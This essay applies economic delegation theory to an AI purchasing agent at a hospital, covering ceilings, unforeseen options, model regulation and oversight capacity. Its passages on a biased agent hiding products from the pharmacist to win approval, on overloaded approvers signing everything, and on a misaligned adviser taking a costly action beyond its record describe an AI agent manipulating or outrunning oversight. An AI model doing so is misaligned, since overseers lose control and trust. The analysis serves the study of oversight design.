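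Suppose the hospital's agent decides how much of an antibiotic to order each month. Let θ be the best order for the hospital, as a fraction of the storeroom's capacity. The agent can work out θ from prices and patient records, while the chief pharmacist knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. But the agent's reward gives too much weight to bulk discounts, so it is highest when the agent orders θ + b, where b is the agent's *bias*. If the agent orders y, the hospital loses (y − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

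### The best ceiling

If the pharmacist lets the agent order any amount, it always orders b too much and the hospital loses b². If she doesn't delegate, she orders half a storeroom every month, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. She can do better than either by setting a ceiling, c. The agent then orders θ + b when θ is below c − b, and orders exactly c when θ is higher. The expected loss is

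L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

which works out as

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3

As the ceiling c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is negative when c is below 1 − b and positive when c is above it. The loss is therefore smallest when the ceiling is 1 − b, where it equals b² − 4b³/3. These formulas apply when b is less than one half.

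*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a more general condition. The best ceiling is the order the pharmacist herself would place if she knew only that the agent had reached the ceiling. With a bias of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.9, the agent reaches the ceiling whenever θ is above 0.8. The average θ in those months is 0.9, which equals the ceiling.

| Bias (b) | Best ceiling | Months in which the agent orders what it wants | Loss with the ceiling | Loss with a free hand | Loss without delegation |
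|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, delegating itself provides nearly all the benefit, and the ceiling reduces the remaining loss by only 13%. With a bias of 0.4, an unrestricted agent does almost twice as much harm as an uninformed pharmacist, and even the best ceiling makes delegation only slightly worthwhile. At 0.5, the ceiling falls to half a storeroom. The agent orders that amount every month, so the pharmacist would do just as well placing the order herself.

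She needs no other limit in this case. The agent never wants too small an order, so a minimum would be pointless. If she banned a range of orders in the middle, the agent would sometimes order less but sometimes more. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, extended the analysis to other kinds of bias and found when a single unbroken range is best. A range with gaps can be better if the agent's wishes change too little when the facts change.

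Gaps also help when only a few situations are possible. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) gives the example of a jury that is too eager to convict. If the defendant is either guilty of murder or innocent, such a jury might still choose manslaughter as a compromise. The judge forbids that verdict, so the jury acquits unless the evidence proves murder.

### How much the agent alone knows

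The best ceiling also depends on how uncertain the pharmacist is. Suppose the hospital expands, and the best order can now be anywhere from 0 to W times the old storeroom. The ceiling becomes W − b, and the agent orders what it wants in a fraction 1 − 2b/W of months. The loss is b² − 4b³/(3W) with the ceiling and W²/12 without delegation. For a bias of 0.4:

| Range of θ (W) | Best ceiling | Months in which the agent orders what it wants | Loss with the ceiling | Loss without delegation |
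|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 60% | 0.117 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 80% | 0.139 | 1.333 |

For a given bias, the more the agent alone knows, the more freedom it should have. Delegation hardly helps when W is 1, but when W is 4, the loss from refusing to delegate is almost ten times the loss from delegating under the ceiling. This counts against restricting an agent most where people know least, as they are naturally inclined to do.

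This result assumes a fixed bias. If the bias doubles whenever the range doubles, b/W stays the same and so does the agent's share of freedom. An agent's bias may well grow when it has more to decide. Anesi and Seidmann also show that the result depends on how the uncertainty grows. It holds when the range widens evenly in both directions, but they construct a case with three possible situations in which greater uncertainty makes delegation less valuable.

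They also reach the more surprising conclusion that a biased agent can serve its principal better if it knows *less*. With a bias of 0.2, a fully informed agent under the best ceiling causes a loss of 0.029. Suppose instead that the agent learns only whether θ is in the lower or upper half of the range, and may order either 0.25 or 0.75. In a low month it expects θ to be 0.25 and wants to order 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it orders 0.25. In a high month it orders 0.75. The pharmacist would have made the same choices, and the loss falls to 0.021. An agent that knew θ exactly would order 0.75 whenever θ was above 0.3, including in some months when the pharmacist would prefer 0.25.

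The hospital could therefore gain by giving a biased agent a monthly summary instead of the full records. This is harder with a superhuman agent, which might infer the missing details from prices or delivery dates.

### What the pharmacist has to know

In the standard model, the only thing the pharmacist doesn't know is θ. She knows every order the agent could place, what each would do for any value of θ, how likely each value is, and how large the bias is. But the argument against tight bounds is about cases where the most valuable actions are ones nobody has thought of, with effects nobody has foreseen. The model can't show how much freedom to allow in those cases. It does fit an agent whose advantage over people is in choosing among familiar actions, which describes much of the hospital's purchasing.

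A mistake about the bias can cause a large loss. If the pharmacist believes the bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.4, she sets the ceiling at 0.9 and the loss is 0.102, which is worse than not delegating. If she believes it is 0.4 when it is really 0.1, the loss is 0.027, which is three times the loss with the right ceiling but only a third of the loss without delegation.

Suppose she thinks the two values are equally likely. The average bias is 0.25, which would suggest a ceiling of 0.75. But harm grows with the square of the bias, so the best ceiling depends on the average of b² and is

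1 − √((0.1² + 0.4²)/2) ≈ 0.71

People have reason to give an agent more freedom when they are unsure of the facts, and less when they are unsure what it wants. With a superhuman agent, they would usually be unsure of both, and they would have to estimate the size of each uncertainty before they could use the model to work out which matters more.

### Options the agent keeps to itself

Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, drop the assumption that the principal knows every possible action. She can permit only the actions she knows about, but the agent knows them all and can reveal some before she decides what to permit. One of their applications concerns a purchasing manager who works from a list of approved products.

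Suppose the hospital's agent buys infusion pumps, which range from basic to elaborate, and always wants a pump 0.1 grades above the best one for the hospital. If the pharmacist knew about every pump on the market, she would permit everything up to grade 0.9. The agent does better by hiding every pump between about 0.82 and 0.98 from her. The nearest pumps she knows about are then equally far above and below 0.9, so she is willing to permit the one at 0.98 as well as everything up to 0.82. The agent gives up the pumps between 0.82 and 0.9 but gets the one at 0.98, which she would otherwise have banned.

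The hospital's loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0095, compared with 0.01 if the agent could choose freely. The amounts are small because the bias is small, but hiding options removes about two-thirds of the ceiling's benefit. Every pump the agent can buy is still on a list that the pharmacist wrote and understood. So a tight envelope can still favour the agent if the agent influences which options the people who wrote it know about.

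Auster and Pavoni found some evidence for this pattern among about 1,400 retail investors in Italy. Financial advisers offered the less knowledgeable investors fewer products, and those investors saw the products as more extreme. The data are self-reported, and advisers could have had innocent reasons for offering beginners fewer products.

The pharmacist can protect herself without learning about every pump. If she already knows about the one at 0.9, the agent does best by revealing all the others. She should therefore spend her limited time looking for options close to where she would set the limit. She could also ask a rival supplier or a different agent what is missing from the list.

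Whether the envelope lists permitted or forbidden actions also matters. If it lists only forbidden actions, the agent may take any action the pharmacist doesn't know about, so it has no reason to tell her about any of them. The two kinds of list can describe the same envelope when people know every possible action, but otherwise only a list of permitted actions protects them from the actions they don't know about.

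The pharmacist might also let the agent request approval for new pumps later, once it knows what a ward needs. This would help the hospital if the agent still revealed the same options at the start, because the pharmacist could approve a moderate pump when it was the right one. But being able to ask later gives the agent a reason to reveal less at first. In the example, later requests leave the hospital better off only if the pharmacist already knew a pump within about 0.12 grades of the best ceiling. If the nearest pump she knew was 0.2 grades away, the agent could eventually get any pump it wanted, and the ceiling would have no effect.

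When an agent proposes whatever it likes and a person approves what she understands, she approves too much because each request looks reasonable by itself. She may understand a proposal perfectly and still not know what the agent left out. For example, she can't ask why the agent didn't propose a slightly cheaper pump if she doesn't know that one exists.

Auster and Pavoni assume that the principal fully understands an option as soon as the agent reveals it. Their results therefore apply to solutions that people can't anticipate but can recognize, and not to ones like the expensive antibiotic.

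### Simple models and complex ones

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares two ways to regulate the prediction models that lenders and hospitals use. The first, which some people favor, allows only models simple enough for a regulator to understand completely. This is a kind of tight bound, since the regulator could work out beforehand how the model would treat any applicant. The second allows complex models but controls a simplified description of them.

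A regulator can't follow a model that combines hundreds of variables. But she can find the formula in five variables that comes closest to reproducing its predictions, and require the weights in that formula to take the values she wants. The lender then controls everything the formula leaves out. Let f be the regulator's ideal predictions and g the lender's. Let e(·) be the average squared error that remains when a few variables reproduce something as well as they can. If the two sides want different predictions for the same people, the regulator should allow complex models when

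e(g − f) < e(f)

The regulator should allow complex models when her disagreement with the lender is easier to summarize than a good model is. If they disagree only about, say, how to treat people with a certain kind of loan, she can control that and leave the rest alone. If they disagree in many small ways that no short formula captures, a simple model may be safer.

The test used about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. Complex models with 518 variables and simple ones with five were built on 80% of the files and tested on the rest. The imagined lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The regulator also wanted accurate predictions, but with a smaller gap between minority applicants' scores and everyone else's.

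| Lender's model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, controlled through variables that predict repayment | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, controlled through variables that predict minority status | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The simple model was less accurate than either controlled model and had a larger gap. The regulator did best when she chose variables related to her concern rather than those that best described the model as a whole. This almost eliminated the gap and added a little over half as much error as the simple model did.

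A second test was less favourable to the lender. The regulator now cared about accuracy in a recession, and the researchers assumed that 50,000 rejected applicants would all repay in good times and all default in bad ones. The controlled complex model had a lower error than the lender's simple model in the recession (0.156 against 0.196) but a higher error in good times (0.125 against 0.104). The lender gave good times 80% of the weight, so by its own measure it would have preferred its simple model. Blattner and colleagues describe complex models with controls as better for both sides, which is true if the alternative is the simple model the regulator would choose, but not if it is the lender's.

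Simplicity can also create a conflict where none existed. Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that predicts heart attacks. The company wants it to be accurate for patients in general, while one hospital cares about its own patients, who are older. If the model can use all the relevant facts, both want the same prediction for each patient. If it can use only two or three, it will be wrong about some patients, and the company and the hospital will disagree about which patients those should be.

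These results support controlling the consequences people care about and leaving the method open. But the regulator can't choose the right variables unless she knows what she and the lender disagree about. She knew to look for a gap between groups, but a hospital might not know to look for internal bleeding a year after a change of blood thinner. The theory also assumes that she knows the true relationship between the variables and repayment, which is a reasonable simplification for credit cards but much less reasonable for an unfamiliar treatment.

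### Trusting an agent with one problem or with all of them

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when a principal should delegate a decision to an agent, given the agent's accuracy, its *alignment* (how closely its aims match hers) and its *reach* (the actions and problems it has access to). The principal may be unsure both what the agent wants and what it believes.

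They prove that trusting an agent with *every* problem requires near-perfect alignment. Suppose that, even after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the principal would prefer action x to action y and the agent would prefer y. She shouldn't delegate a problem whose only options are x and y, so she can trust the agent with every problem only if no such disagreement exists. Greater knowledge doesn't remove this requirement, because a better-informed agent with the wrong aims still picks y.

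Delegating particular problems is much less demanding. In one of their examples, a box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability. The principal may open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut. If she always opens it, she earns $2 on average. An adviser knows one amount that is *not* in the box, but he values whatever is inside at either $4 more or $3 less than she does, with equal probability. If he shared her values, his choices would earn her $2.33, or 33 cents more than always opening the box. His distorted values reduce that by 42 cents, to about $1.92, so she should decide for herself. If his lower valuation were only $1 below hers, his choices would earn her about $2.17, so he would be worth using even though he would still be misaligned.

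The hospital can apply the same reasoning separately to each kind of decision. The agent's preference for bulk discounts may hardly matter for bandages, which keep for years, but it matters more for a vaccine that expires in a month. The pharmacist can let the agent buy bandages without deciding whether she trusts it in general.

An agent's reach complicates this, because an agent that can do more also faces different problems. In another example, the principal has access to three boxes. If she opens only those worth opening, they are worth $2, $0 and $0 on average. An adviser with exactly her beliefs and values has access to the same three boxes and two more, worth $2.50 and $5. For a box picked at random from those available, she can expect 67 cents and he can expect $1.90. She would gain by delegating to him even if he charged $1 a box.

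But greater reach can make delegation worse. Suppose a misaligned adviser could also open a sixth box, and would choose to, even though it would cost her $20. Her average result would fall from a gain of $1.90 to a loss of $1.75. His judgment about the first five boxes would be as good as before, and she could not have predicted the loss from a record of his choices among them.

An agent that can negotiate with four hundred suppliers at once will receive offers that no human buyer ever received, such as a large discount for a secret five-year contract. The hospital's purchasing records are therefore a poor guide to how the agent will respond to such offers. Letting the agent accept only standard contracts, for example, would limit it to decisions the hospital has evidence about, but the hospital would also give up the new offers, some of which may have been the best reason for using the agent.

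Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties consistently maximise expected benefit, which neither people nor current AI systems do. For the wider comparison, the principal also has to estimate how often the agent will meet each kind of problem. She can do this for boxes with listed contents, but for a superhuman agent it would require some of the foresight she lacks. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning from repeated trials when the stakes are low, but note that this works less well as the stakes rise.

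### Authority on paper and in practice

A formally tight bound can constrain an agent very little in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. A manager may have the right to reject any proposal but lack the time to study it. If her aims are close enough to her subordinate's, her best choice is to approve what he suggests, since she might pick something worse herself. If the chief pharmacist can properly study only one proposal in five but signs them all, the agent has real authority over the other four. Overload and urgent decisions shift real authority to the subordinate.

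Aghion and Tirole also found that close supervision reduces a subordinate's effort. A subordinate who expects his manager to overrule him gains less from finding good projects, so he puts less effort into looking for them. Ball and Gao obtain a related result for an agent that has to work to get its information. The best delegation set can then exclude the choice the agent would make without investigating, which gives the agent more reason to investigate. These findings apply only partly to software, because developers can often set how long an agent searches without having to motivate it. The problem of the overloaded manager still applies fully, because the manager is still a person.

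A field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, measured what advance approval can cost. The economists Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat worked with the provincial government and 600 officers who bought supplies for public offices in 26 districts. Government auditors normally had to approve a purchase before paying for it. The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy. These officers could make small cash purchases without prior approval, and auditors were limited in the documents they could demand for their other purchases. A second group could earn bonuses for good performance, a third had both autonomy and bonuses, and a control group had neither.

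Autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by about 9%, with no fall in quality. The effect was larger where auditors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses did little, except where auditors approved purchases promptly. Even a motivated officer can't get a better price if his supplier has to wait months for the money. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, concludes that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards.

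The experiment is good evidence that the person who approves decisions can be a larger problem than the person who makes them. A hospital deciding how much freedom to give an agent should compare that freedom with supervision by its own pharmacists, who may be slow, overworked or too cautious, rather than with perfect supervision. The result also supports setting limits in advance instead of approving every purchase, at least for small amounts.

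It is much weaker evidence for letting an agent use strategies that nobody has foreseen. The officers were buying ordinary goods such as paper and pens, and anyone could foresee what would happen if they paid less for them. They also bought at human speed and could lose their jobs for stealing. An audit a month later can catch an officer who overpays for paper before he has wasted much money, but it would come too late to stop an agent from placing two hundred antibiotic orders in one afternoon.
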